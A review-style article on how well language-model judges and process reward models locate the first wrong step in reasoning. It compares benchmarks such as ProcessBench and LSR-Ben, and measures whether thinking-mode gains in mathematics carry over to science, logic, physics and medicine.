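# Do reasoning models' gains at finding wrong steps carry over from mathematics to code, science, logic and agents?

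## Locating the first wrong step, and what was measured in mathematics

Error localization is the task of naming the earliest wrong step in a piece of written reasoning, or saying that there is none. It became a standard test for language models after they began solving problems by writing out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that ends in an answer. People who want to rely on such a solution need more than a plausible answer, and as solutions grow longer and harder, they increasingly use a second model to check the steps. Researchers count this as part of scalable oversight, the effort to supervise AI systems on work that humans find hard to judge unaided. Much of the early measurement comes from mathematics, where models that reason at length before answering improved quickly. It is harder to say whether that improvement carries over to programs, scientific arguments, logical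 deductions and the runs of AI agents, partly because "carries over" can mean several things.

### The task

A short example comes from Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProcessBench*. The problem asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small open model wrote, in essence, this:

1. Cosine repeats every 360°.
2. 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
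4. Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
5. Hence n = 28.

The third step is wrong because the model dropped the minus sign in the identity cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. The correct answer is 152. A judge gets credit only for answering "step 3".

The fourth step shows why benchmark builders ask only for the first error. It is a true statement about cosine, and the fifth step follows from it, but both belong to a derivation that has already gone wrong. Two competent readers could label them differently. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, also stopped labelling at the first mistake. They pointed out that when nobody can look up the final answer, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, instead count every step that rests on an earlier mistake as wrong. This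 choice affects the labels of later steps but not the location of the first error.

The treatment of gaps in reasoning changes which step counts as the first error. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. Pandit and colleagues give no credit to a claim without sufficient support. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, labelled physics solutions and did not count a plausible but unproved claim as an error. These conventions may affect scores. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, trained two small judges by the same recipe, one on human labels and one on labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The Lean-trained judge scored 4 to 14 points higher than the other on four benchmarks and 8 points lower on ProcessBench. They attribute the lower score to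 ProcessBench's short solutions, which resemble the other judge's training data, and to ProcessBench's rule on missing justifications.

### The judges

A critic is a model that judges another model's work. Most critics in this literature are general language models prompted to give the number of the first wrong step. Specialised judges come in two main kinds. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole solution, and developers usually train it on whether the final answer matched the known one. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. To train theirs, Lightman and colleagues paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and released the labels as PRM800K. They then sampled many solutions to each problem in a subset of MATH, a set of competition problems, and kept the one their PRM ranked highest. This solved 78.2% of the problems, more than the same procedure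 did with an ORM.

A PRM of this type reads the solution once and outputs its scores without working anything out first. A prompted critic can recompute a sum or test an identity at a specific angle before giving its verdict, and Zheng and colleagues credit this for the top critics' better results. Reasoning models go further, because their developers train them to write a long chain of thought before answering. Users can switch this off in many of these models, so researchers can compare the same model with and without thinking.

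### How the score works

A judge can miss errors, and it can also invent them. Zheng and colleagues therefore compute two accuracies. On flawed solutions the judge must name the exact step; on sound ones it must report no error. The localization F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × A(flawed) × A(sound) / (A(flawed) + A(sound))

A judge that never reports an error gets 100% on sound solutions and 0% on flawed ones, so its F1 is 0, although its plain average is 50. A judge that gets 90% on sound solutions and 40% on flawed ones has an F1 of 2 × 90 × 40 / 130, or about 55, compared with a plain average of 65.

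Judges very like the first of these exist. On the 200 competition solutions of Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues measured a plain average of 49.4 and an F1 of 2.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model from Meta. Those two figures together imply roughly 98% on sound solutions and 1% on flawed ones. (They call the measure "Balanced F1", because the F1 of most machine-learning papers combines precision and recall, which is a different calculation.)

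An F1 of 50 is well above chance. A judge that guesses by coin toss whether a solution contains an error, and picks one of eight steps at random whenever it guesses that there is one, would be right on half the sound solutions and about 6% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of around 11.

### ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, took problems from four public test sets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH, and the Olympiad-level OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Because models divide their text very unevenly, another model re-divided each solution into steps of comparable size. The team then selected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

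The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had passed a qualifying test. They were also given the reference solutions, because even they hesitated over Olympiad problems without them. Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three had given the same verdict. The team discarded the solutions on which no three agreed, about 30% of the total. The remaining 3,400 cases included 400 from GSM8K and 1,000 from each of the other three sources.

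Discarding the solutions that experts disagreed on makes the labels more trustworthy, but it probably also makes the benchmark easier than the raw material was. Even among the remaining Omni-MATH solutions, the first three annotators all agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed ones, compared with 80.1% of the error-free ones. Such labels are less reliable about where an error is than about whether there is one. In a small physics pilot, Yeadon and colleagues found that pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error and 43% of the time on which step it was.

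The original results are old, but they set the expectation that later work tests outside mathematics. The figures are localization F1 scores reported by Zheng and colleagues.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B (PRM) | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (PRM) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
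| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (critic) | 65.6 | 53.1 | 40.0 | 38.3 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o (critic) | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (reasoning critic) | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini (reasoning critic) | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

GPT-4o was OpenAI's general model of the time, and o1-mini was one of its first reasoning models. o1-mini scored 14 points higher on grade-school problems and 36 points higher on OlympiadBench. On OlympiadBench, GPT-4o correctly identified the first wrong step in 46% of flawed solutions and accepted only 58% of correct ones, so it both missed real errors and reported errors that weren't there. o1-mini's figures were 80% and 96%.

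Other data also show that the older models were weak at this. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave GPT-4o only flawed solutions. It found the first wrong step in 54.5% of grade-school solutions and 39.3% of harder ones from PRM800K. When also given a correct reference solution, it still reached only 63.6% and 43.7%. Across the six models they tested, solving a problem was a poor predictor of finding the error in someone else's attempt at it.

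The table does not clearly show how much of the jump came from longer reasoning, because GPT-4o and o1-mini differ in other ways too. QwQ-32B-Preview also had the benefit of a majority vote over eight answers, which o1-mini did not; with a single deterministic answer, QwQ's average drops to about 49. Pandit and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running the same model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120B, at low and high reasoning effort. Its F1 for judging individual steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6, and that of the smaller gpt-oss-20B rose from 59.7 to 70.9. They then tried to match the smaller model's higher score by having it vote over up to sixteen quick verdicts, but this gained almost nothing. In mathematics, extra reasoning therefore seems to help a model judge steps more than extra samples do.

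By 2026 leading commercial models were scoring about 80 to 85 on ProcessBench, according to Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, so the benchmark does little to distinguish them. Locating errors in mathematics was still not a solved problem. On the mathematics competition solutions in Hard2Verify, most of them open-ended proofs, the best judge of 2025, GPT-5, had a localization F1 of 69.7. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which scores 78.3 on ProcessBench, scored only 37.3 on Hard2Verify.

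### Right answers with flawed steps

Zheng and colleagues drew fixed numbers of solutions with correct final answers and counted how many of them experts had nevertheless marked as flawed. The share was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, a checker that looked only at final answers would have passed all 500 of these solutions, including the 259 flawed ones. Such solutions also introduce errors into the step labels that developers derive automatically from final answers.

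Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, classified the ways a 4-billion-parameter model reached right answers through wrong arguments. Some are coincidences, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In others, the model checks n = 1 and generalises to all n, or makes an error that happens not to affect the quantity in question. In what they call Miracle Steps, the model jumps to the correct expression without a valid derivation. They suspected that the model had memorised these answers, and tested this by making it answer with no reasoning at all. The correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the Miracle Step problems, compared with 63% for the other types. This is consistent with memorisation but doesn't prove it.

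The ProcessBench percentages describe open models of 2024 and earlier, so they are not the error rate of current systems. Mang and colleagues found the problem in stronger models too, at rates from 4 in 29 for GPT-5 to 12 in 25 for o4-mini. But they had picked 32 questions on which their small model reached right answers only through bad reasoning, and that selection inflates these rates. Yeadon and colleagues used a less selected sample of 154 physics solutions with right answers from three frontier models of 2026, and found a false step in 24 of them, or about 16%. A first wrong step does not always matter much, since the argument for the answer failed in only 2 of the 24. The rest contained slips in a line of thought that was abandoned or later repaired, false side remarks, or errors too small to change the result.

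### Three meanings of transfer

The simplest question is how well a judge scores outside mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 3,595 human-labelled solutions in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning, using the same task and F1 metric as ProcessBench. With thinking on, the open model Qwen3-32B scores 76.5 in mathematics and 45.4 on average in the other fields. For someone deciding whether to trust it with a chemistry solution today, the relevant score is 45.4. The gap between the scores reveals little about reasoning, though, because the mathematics and non-mathematics sets also differ in their problems, in the models that wrote the solutions, and in their annotators.

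Comparing the same model with thinking on and off shows whether the gain from thinking also appears outside mathematics, and it cancels most of those differences. Thinking raised Qwen3-32B's score by 10.6 points in mathematics (from 65.9) and by 8.7 points outside it (from 36.7). The model's score outside mathematics was therefore poor, but its gain there was fairly good.

A third question is whether a critic trained on mathematics works in other fields. This question is about training data, and its answer may differ from the answers to the other two. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.4 in the fields that Sun and colleagues cover. An early result was more encouraging. The PRM of Lightman and colleagues, trained on mathematics, picked correct solutions more often than their ORM on high-school Advanced Placement exams in physics (86.7% against 77.8%) and chemistry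 (80.0% against 68.9%). However, those exams involve a lot of calculation, and choosing the best of a hundred solutions is easier than finding the wrong step in one.

For the gain from thinking, a single number is convenient. The transfer ratio divides a model's gain outside mathematics by its gain in mathematics:

transfer ratio = (F1 outside math, thinking on − thinking off) / (F1 in math, thinking on − thinking off)

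For Qwen3-32B, thinking adds 8.7 points outside mathematics and 10.6 points in it, a ratio of 0.82. A ratio of 1 means that thinking adds as many points outside mathematics as in it, 0 means that it adds none outside, and a negative ratio means that it lowers the score there.

The ratio becomes unreliable when the gain in mathematics is close to zero, which tends to happen with models that already score well with thinking off. DeepSeek-v3.2, another open model, gained 1.2 points in mathematics and 1.3 outside, for a ratio of 1.08. A mathematical gain half a point lower would have raised the ratio to 1.9, and one half a point higher would have lowered it to about 0.8. Differences of that size can easily arise between runs, so neither figure would be evidence of strong or weak transfer. The ratio is therefore best reported alongside both gains, and ignored when the mathematical gain is below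 a few points.

A similar quotient had the same problem in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used relative gains instead of points to study how problem-solving skill spreads after training on mathematics. Two of the models ended up with almost the same average on other reasoning tasks, 45.3 and 45.2, up from 30.2, but their transfer scores were 68.6 and 741.5. The second model's score was higher largely because its mathematics average rose only from 27.7 to 32.3, while the first model's rose to 49.8.

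## Science and logic problems judged with thinking on and off

Sun and colleagues ran seven models on LSR-Ben with thinking on and off, including Qwen3-32B, which had a transfer ratio of 0.82. Most of the others behaved differently. The smallest Qwen3 model kept about a sixth of its mathematical gain outside mathematics, while GPT-5.5 gained slightly more outside mathematics than in it. These figures are averages, and results differed widely between fields. In some fields, thinking made a judge worse.

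### How LSR-Ben was made

Sun and colleagues first circulated the benchmark in May 2026 under the name GR-Ben. Its physics, chemistry, biology and computer science problems come from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic and professional subjects. The logic problems come from five existing datasets:

- Deductive: FOLIO, whose problems follow from stated premises by first-order logic and need no outside knowledge.
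- Inductive: MIRAGE, whose problems give facts generated by a hidden rule for transforming vectors.
- Abductive: CauseLogics, a synthetic set in which the solver looks for the deepest cause of an observation.
- Analogical: AnaloBench, in which the solver picks the one of four short stories that most resembles a given one.
- Mixed: LogiQA 2.0, a crowdsourced set whose problems may call for several kinds of reasoning at once.

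Fifteen models, from Llama-3.2-3B to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, wrote the solutions, and Qwen3-32B divided them into steps of similar size. Three annotators with bachelor's degrees, in the relevant subject for science problems, then marked the first wrong step in each solution, the type of error and why it was wrong. Annotators who disagreed saw each other's marks and reasons, and had two rounds to change their answers or defend them. The team dropped solutions on which no two annotators agreed, and solutions that had a wrong answer but no error that any annotator could find. This removed about 15% of the solutions and left 1,763 with errors and 1,832 without.

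### Gains by model

Sun and colleagues report localization F1 scores but no transfer ratios. The ratios below are calculated from their scores, using the average across the nine fields as the score outside mathematics and the ProcessBench score as the one for mathematics.

| Model | Gain in math | Gain outside math | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +19.5 | +3.2 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.4 | +5.3 | 0.32 |
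| Qwen3-14B | +16.6 | +7.9 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-32B | +10.6 | +8.7 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.5 | +7.4 | +8.8 | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | +1.2 | +1.3 | too unstable to use |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | about +1 | about +1 | too unstable to use |

The four Qwen3 models are the easiest to compare because they belong to one family. With thinking on, they all score between 73.6 and 76.5 in mathematics. Outside mathematics, scores range from 29.3 for the smallest model to 36.7 for the largest with thinking off, and from 32.5 to 45.4 with thinking on. A small model with thinking on can therefore almost replace a large one for checking mathematics, but not for checking the other fields.

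The rise in the ratio from 0.16 to 0.82 somewhat overstates the effect of model size. Qwen3-32B has a high ratio partly because it was already better at mathematics with thinking off, so it had less to gain there. If it had gained 16.5 points in mathematics, as the two middle models did, its ratio would have been 0.53.

GPT-5.5's ratio calls for similar caution. The first version of the paper tested GPT-5.2 instead, and thinking raised that model's score by 4.1 points in mathematics (from 77.2 to 81.3) and by 7.9 points outside it (from 47.0 to 54.9), a ratio of 1.93. But the gain in mathematics took GPT-5.2 into the range where leading models' scores are close together, while its lower scores elsewhere left far more room to improve. Ratios above 1 are therefore good evidence that the gain from thinking extends beyond mathematics, but weak evidence that it is larger outside mathematics. The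 commercial models' scores also come from single runs, whereas the open models' scores are averages of three.

Gemini-3.8-flash had the best scores outside mathematics even with thinking off, averaging 63.7. It correctly identified the wrong step in 51% of flawed solutions and accepted 87% of sound ones. It and DeepSeek-v3.2 may gain so little from thinking because the prompt asks every judge to review the solution step by step. A strong model can do much of its checking in the visible answer, so it can still reason with thinking off. Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation.

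### Gains by field

The next table shows the gains by field and the share of flawed solutions whose first error was a miscalculation or incorrect outside knowledge. GPT-5.2 represents the commercial models.

| Field | Calculation errors | Knowledge errors | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 18.4% | 19.6% | +18.2 | +15.0 | +11.0 | +7.8 | +14.1 |
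| Chemistry | 46.5% | 13.0% | +13.8 | +10.4 | +8.5 | +17.7 | +9.8 |
| Computer science | 3.0% | 27.1% | +7.3 | +2.5 | +18.0 | +12.6 | +2.8 |
| Biology | 4.7% | 43.5% | +0.8 | +1.5 | +7.0 | +2.3 | +2.2 |
| Inductive | 6.9% | 0% | +14.5 | +13.9 | +12.4 | +17.0 | +19.2 |
| Deductive | 0% | 0% | +0.6 | +6.1 | +12.0 | +5.4 | +9.7 |
| Mixed | 0% | 5.5% | −2.9 | +6.0 | +7.7 | +0.6 | −3.9 |
| Analogical | 0% | 0% | −9.5 | −2.2 | +2.1 | +3.8 | −9.8 |
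| Abductive | 0% | 0% | −13.2 | −6.0 | −8.3 | +10.9 | +26.9 |

Each field has about 400 solutions, only half of them flawed, so chance alone can easily move a score by three points, but it can't explain the differences of ten points or more.

The Qwen3 models' average gains across the four sciences ranged from 7 to 11 points, with no trend by size. Across the five kinds of logic, their average gains rose with size, from −2.1 points for the smallest model to 3.6, 5.2 and 7.5 for the larger ones. The small models' low ratios therefore come mainly from logic. On science alone, even Qwen3-4B has a ratio of about 0.5.

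Thinking may help when a judge can recalculate something but do little when the judge needs to know a fact. The sciences fit this fairly well. Gains were large in physics and chemistry, and small in biology for every model except Qwen3-14B. A judge that doesn't know which enzyme acts on which molecule won't find out by thinking longer. Computer science fits less well, because two of the Qwen3 models gained more than 12 points there even though it has few calculation errors and many knowledge errors. But the calculation category may be too narrow to cover everything a judge can work out. One of the problems asks for the value of a short Python expression, which a judge can work out even if an annotator would label a mistake in it as a logic error.

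Comparing the models' miss rates gives a better test. With thinking off, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-flash each missed over 47% of the calculation errors, while DeepSeek-v3.2 missed only 19%. If thinking mainly adds recalculation, DeepSeek-v3.2 should have had little to gain in chemistry, where calculation errors are most common. It gained 3.3 points there, compared with 9.8 for GPT-5.2 and 12.7 for Gemini-3-flash. Three models is a small sample, but the results could have contradicted this prediction and did not.

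The logic results do not fit that interpretation. Almost none of these problems require outside knowledge, yet the effect of thinking ranges from strongly positive to strongly negative. Inductive problems may benefit because a judge can check a proposed rule against the given facts. Abductive problems also come with explicit rules, but the three smaller Qwen3 models did worse on them with thinking on. Qwen3-4B fell from 19.0 to 5.8, so it either recognised fewer than 6% of the sound solutions or located fewer than 6% of the errors. Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.2 gained on the same problems. Being able to check a step is apparently not enough if the model loses track during a long check.

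In analogical reasoning, four of the seven models in the first version of the paper did worse with thinking on, including Gemini-3-flash, which lost 13.5 points. Sun and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, arguing that these problems depend on surface similarities between stories. Another possible explanation is that the labels are more subjective in this category, since whether a step in a comparison of two stories is wrong can be a matter of taste. A judge that thinks longer may then find more to object to. The published scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

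### Step scorers trained on mathematics

The results for process reward models bear on the question of training data. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 41 points lower outside mathematics than in it, which was typical. Universal-PRM-7B fell from 77.8 in mathematics to 28.7 outside it, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B from 73.5 to 26.5, and Llemma-OPRM-7B from 45.9 to 9.3. Random guessing would score about 7 on solutions of this length, so the weakest of these models did little better than chance.

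The scores fell mostly because the models failed to flag errors. Averaged over the nine fields, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B accepted 82% of sound solutions and located the error in 27% of flawed ones. In abductive reasoning, it located the error in 4.5% of flawed solutions. Inductive reasoning was the one field where it also rejected most of the sound solutions.

A badly placed threshold could explain why PRMs miss these errors. If a PRM gives wrong chemistry steps slightly lower scores than right ones, but all the scores are above the threshold that suits mathematics, raising the threshold would recover much of the lost performance. For PRMs that output a plain score, including Universal-PRM-7B, Sun and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each field, using 40 labelled solutions. Universal-PRM-7B still lost 49 points, so thresholds can't be the main problem.

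The ranking of judges also changed. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored well above Qwen3-4B with thinking off, at 73.5 against 54.1. Outside mathematics, Qwen3-4B was slightly ahead, at 29.3 against 26.5. Broader training data helped one PRM somewhat. VersaPRM, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on many subjects, averaged 34.1 outside mathematics despite scoring only 51.5 in mathematics. Two 7-billion-parameter PRMs trained partly on formal logic and planning problems averaged 23.5 and 28.8, no better than the best mathematical PRMs of that size.

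Sun and colleagues also counted how often judges let the first wrong step pass for each type of error. They tested the four best PRMs and the four best general models, with thinking off for the general models. A "factual" error is a step that contradicts something stated in the problem.

| Type of first error | Missed by PRMs | Missed by general models |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 69.6% | 33.1% |
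| Factual | 54.6% | 25.8% |
| Calculation | 56.3% | 42.1% |
| Logical | 53.2% | 30.4% |
| All errors | 55.3% | 31.7% |

PRMs were weakest on knowledge errors, as one would expect of models trained on mathematics. They also missed over half of the calculation errors, which is more surprising because that type is closest to their training. More than half of the calculation errors come from chemistry, so the models may be able to spot wrong arithmetic but miss it when it involves moles and concentrations. General models raised more false alarms in flawed solutions, naming a step before the real error in 26% of cases, compared with 21% for PRMs.

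### Longer solutions and less expert annotators

The lower scores outside mathematics may have causes other than failed transfer. LSR-Ben solutions average 13.7 steps, compared with 7.1 in ProcessBench, so there are more places to go wrong. The LSR-Ben annotators had less training than Zheng and colleagues' annotators, who also had reference solutions. Sun and colleagues discarded a much smaller share of contested solutions than Zheng and colleagues did. The LSR-Ben solutions also came from more model families and mostly from newer models, whose mistakes may be harder to spot. Six of the fifteen models that wrote the solutions were Qwen3 models, including the four later used as judges, and a judge may miss errors it could have made itself.

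Solution length does not explain the gap. The mixed logic problems have the shortest solutions in LSR-Ben, averaging 8.0 steps, slightly fewer than in the Olympiad-level solutions in ProcessBench. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B scored 46.2 on the mixed logic problems, almost exactly its average for all nine fields and 30 points below its score in mathematics.

Label quality is harder to rule out. Annotators were unanimous on 76% of the LSR-Ben solutions after two rounds of discussion. This figure can't be compared with ProcessBench's lower rates for flawed solutions, because those rates are based on separate verdicts.

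Wrong labels also shrink the measured gain from thinking, because a judge that starts finding the real error gets no credit when the label marks a different step. For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose that thinking helped equally everywhere, that ProcessBench's labels were perfect, and that wrong labels outside mathematics were the only difference. Qwen3-32B's ratio of 0.82 would then imply that about 18% of the labels outside mathematics were wrong. That is quite possible, so wrong labels could explain the shortfall of this model, the largest Qwen3 model. The smallest, Qwen3-4B, has a ratio of 0.16, which would imply an implausible 84%, so its shortfall is almost certainly real.

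### Harder physics, with and without the answer

Physics was among the fields where thinking helped most, but the MMLU-Pro questions are not especially hard for current models. In a study from September 2026, Yeadon and colleagues used 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which was built to be difficult for frontier models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted all 79. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but a false step.

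Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Separately, two language models debated every solution and proposed labels. The lead author resolved disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. When both sides named a step, they named the same one 51% of the time.

Eight models then acted as judges. Without the reference answer, they named the first false step in 26.1% of flawed solutions on average, compared with about 8% if they had placed the same number of flags at random. They accepted 65.5% of sound solutions. These averages give a localization F1 of about 37, similar to the Qwen3 models' scores outside mathematics. Yeadon and colleagues did not run the same judge with thinking on and off, so their results don't measure the gain from thinking.

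The judges differed widely in how well they could tell flawed solutions from sound ones. Yeadon and colleagues averaged each judge's accuracy on the two groups, ignoring where it placed the error, so guessing gives 50%. Qwen3-32B reached 52.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.5%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 84.4%. The best judges of 2026 can evidently do this task fairly well in a field outside mathematics, even on hard questions.

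Uncertain labels lowered the localization score, but not by enough to explain why it was so low. On the 19 flawed solutions where the physicists, the debating models and the final label agreed, the judges found the faulty step 38.2% of the time. These solutions probably also contain the clearest errors.

The study's main experiment tested the effect of giving judges the correct answer. They located 37.9% of the errors with it and 26.1% without it. They flagged far more of the solutions with wrong answers, which they could do by comparing the final number with the correct one. They did no better on the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, where the measured change was a fall of 8 points (confidence interval −20 to +3).

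Yeadon and colleagues then kept the solutions fixed and gave seven of the judges false answers presented as correct. When the false answer matched a solution's wrong conclusion, the share of flawed solutions that judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a judge had located the error exactly when given no answer. Judges passed the solution in 98 of these cases when given the matching false answer, compared with 2 when given the true one. Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were as easily misled as weaker judges.

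The reverse manipulation made judges report errors that weren't there. When the team gave them 50 sound solutions along with a wrong answer presented as correct, the share they flagged as wrong rose by 58 points. In 83% of the new false alarms, the judge marked a step in the middle of the argument rather than the conclusion. A judge that seems to have located a mistake may therefore have only detected that the final answer differs from the supplied one and then picked a step to mark. Scores from tests that supply the answer are not comparable with those from ProcessBench or LSR-Ben, whose judges see only the problem and the solution.

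### Inserted errors in medical reasoning

LSR-Ben does not cover medicine, but in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four general models on 450 medical solutions and on the grade-school part of ProcessBench. They inserted an error into half of the medical solutions, left the rest unchanged, and used the position of each insertion as the label. They compared a single reading of the whole solution with their own longer procedure, PRO, and did not compare thinking on and off either.

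PRO checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether it can support the next step. If a step passes only the first check, the model splits it and the next step into smaller pieces and checks again. Once it finds a suspicious place, it lists up to five steps that might be the source, rewrites each one, and checks whether the rewrite removes the problem. The idea is that a mistake often looks fine where it occurs and becomes apparent only in later steps.

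In one example, the problem is to work out what damaged the islet cells of a ten-year-old boy who has recent-onset diabetes and needs daily insulin. Step 2 makes an unsupported causal claim. Steps 3 and 4 correctly describe the genetics and immunology of type 1 diabetes. Step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", but furosemide is a diuretic, and beta cells produce insulin. A method that only checks forwards identified step 5 as the error, while PRO identified step 2, which is the labelled error.

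The F1 scores below follow from the two accuracies that Wang and colleagues report for each model.

| Model | Grade-school math, one reading | Grade-school math, PRO | Medicine, one reading | Medicine, PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 62.6 | 79.1 | 30.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 77.1 | 83.2 | 41.1 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 80.0 | 87.4 | 38.3 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 79.4 | 80.1 | 20.6 | 41.3 |

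When the models read each solution once, they scored about 42 points lower in medicine than in grade-school mathematics. That gap is weak evidence about transfer, because it compares some of the easiest mathematics available with clinical cases. The gains from PRO are more informative. PRO added about 8 points on average in mathematics and 14 in medicine, so extra checking that someone else organises for the model also helps outside mathematics. With PRO, the models located 37% of the errors in medicine, up from 25%, but accepted only 70% of the unmodified solutions, down from 78%.

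The unmodified solutions are a weak point of this test. Wang and colleagues count all of them as correct, but DeepSeek-v3.2 accepted only a third of them in a single reading. The model may have rejected far too many correct solutions, or some of the solutions may contain unlabelled mistakes.

Wang and colleagues took their method of inserting errors from *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team from ProcessBench's. *MedPRMBench* used language models to insert 14 types of clinical error, such as a deleted safety check or an invented test result, and 86 physicians reviewed the results. On this benchmark, the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 86% of the wrong steps but accepted only 16% of the correct steps in the same solutions. An earlier version of QwQ was among the better critics in mathematics. A reasoning model can evidently start rejecting most steps,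 right or wrong, when it moves to an unfamiliar field.

A PRM that Zheng, Wang and colleagues trained on similar insertions located 89% of the first errors exactly. Inserted errors may be easier to learn than natural ones because a sentence written by a model can stand out. The team argues against this because their PRM caught more errors in solutions written by experts (81%) than in machine-written ones (69%). But an inserted sentence should stand out most in human-written text, so this comparison doesn't rule out the explanation.

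The same team also tested transfer between mathematics and medicine in both directions. Of the mathematical PRMs that they could run reliably, the best caught 32% of the wrong medical steps. Their own PRM, trained only on medical labels from a Qwen3-8B base, scored 55.3 on ProcessBench, up from 10.8 before training and about level with the PRM that Zheng and colleagues had trained on PRM800K. A Llama model of the same size, trained on the same medical data, judged medical steps equally well but scored only 25.2 on ProcessBench. Both models probably learned how to mark steps from the medical labels, while their ability to check the mathematics probably depended on the base model's earlier training.

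## Math-trained step scorers on college subjects from law to biology

Developers have mostly used PRMs to choose among sampled answers, as Lightman and colleagues did in mathematics. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether PRMs trained on mathematics could do this in 14 college subjects. These PRMs improved the answers in mathematics, physics and chemistry but made almost no difference in law or history. A PRM they trained on all 14 subjects did much better. However, a PRM can choose better answers without finding the wrong steps, so these results are only indirect evidence of how well PRMs find them.

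### From step scores to an answer

Zeng and colleagues took about 150 MMLU-Pro questions per subject, with up to ten answer options each. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote 128 solutions to each question. Their baseline was a plain majority vote, in which the most common answer wins. A PRM can turn this into a weighted vote:

1. The PRM gives every step a score between 0 and 1, with a high score for a step that is probably correct.
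2. Each solution gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, because one bad step can spoil an argument.
3. Each answer gets the sum of the scores of the solutions that reach it, and the answer with the highest total wins.

As a formula:

total for answer a = Σ min(step scores of S), over all solutions S that end in a

Suppose three of five solutions answer A, with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other two answer B, with scores of 0.9 and 0.7. A majority vote picks A, but the weighted vote picks B by 1.6 to 0.6. A simpler method, best-of-N, keeps the solution with the highest score.

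### Gains by subject

The next table shows the accuracy of a majority vote over 16 solutions and the points a weighted vote added. Zheng and colleagues trained the Qwen PRM on PRM800K for ProcessBench. Zeng and colleagues trained the Llama PRM on the same mathematical labels, then trained it further on all 14 subjects to produce VersaPRM.

| Subject | Majority vote | Qwen PRM (math) | Llama PRM (math) | VersaPRM |
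|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | +4.8 | +3.0 | +6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 | +6.3 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | +2.0 | +1.8 | +7.5 |
| Engineering | 51.7 | +1.5 | +0.6 | +3.6 |
| Computer science | 55.8 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +2.8 |
| Business | 61.3 | +1.7 | +1.3 | +3.2 |
| Economics | 62.0 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +2.3 |
| Biology | 75.4 | +0.3 | +1.0 | +4.6 |
| Health | 63.4 | +0.1 | +1.1 | +2.1 |
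| Psychology | 61.6 | +0.7 | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| Law | 35.9 | +0.4 | +1.0 | +7.9 |
| History | 49.2 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +4.3 |
| Other | 55.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +3.5 |

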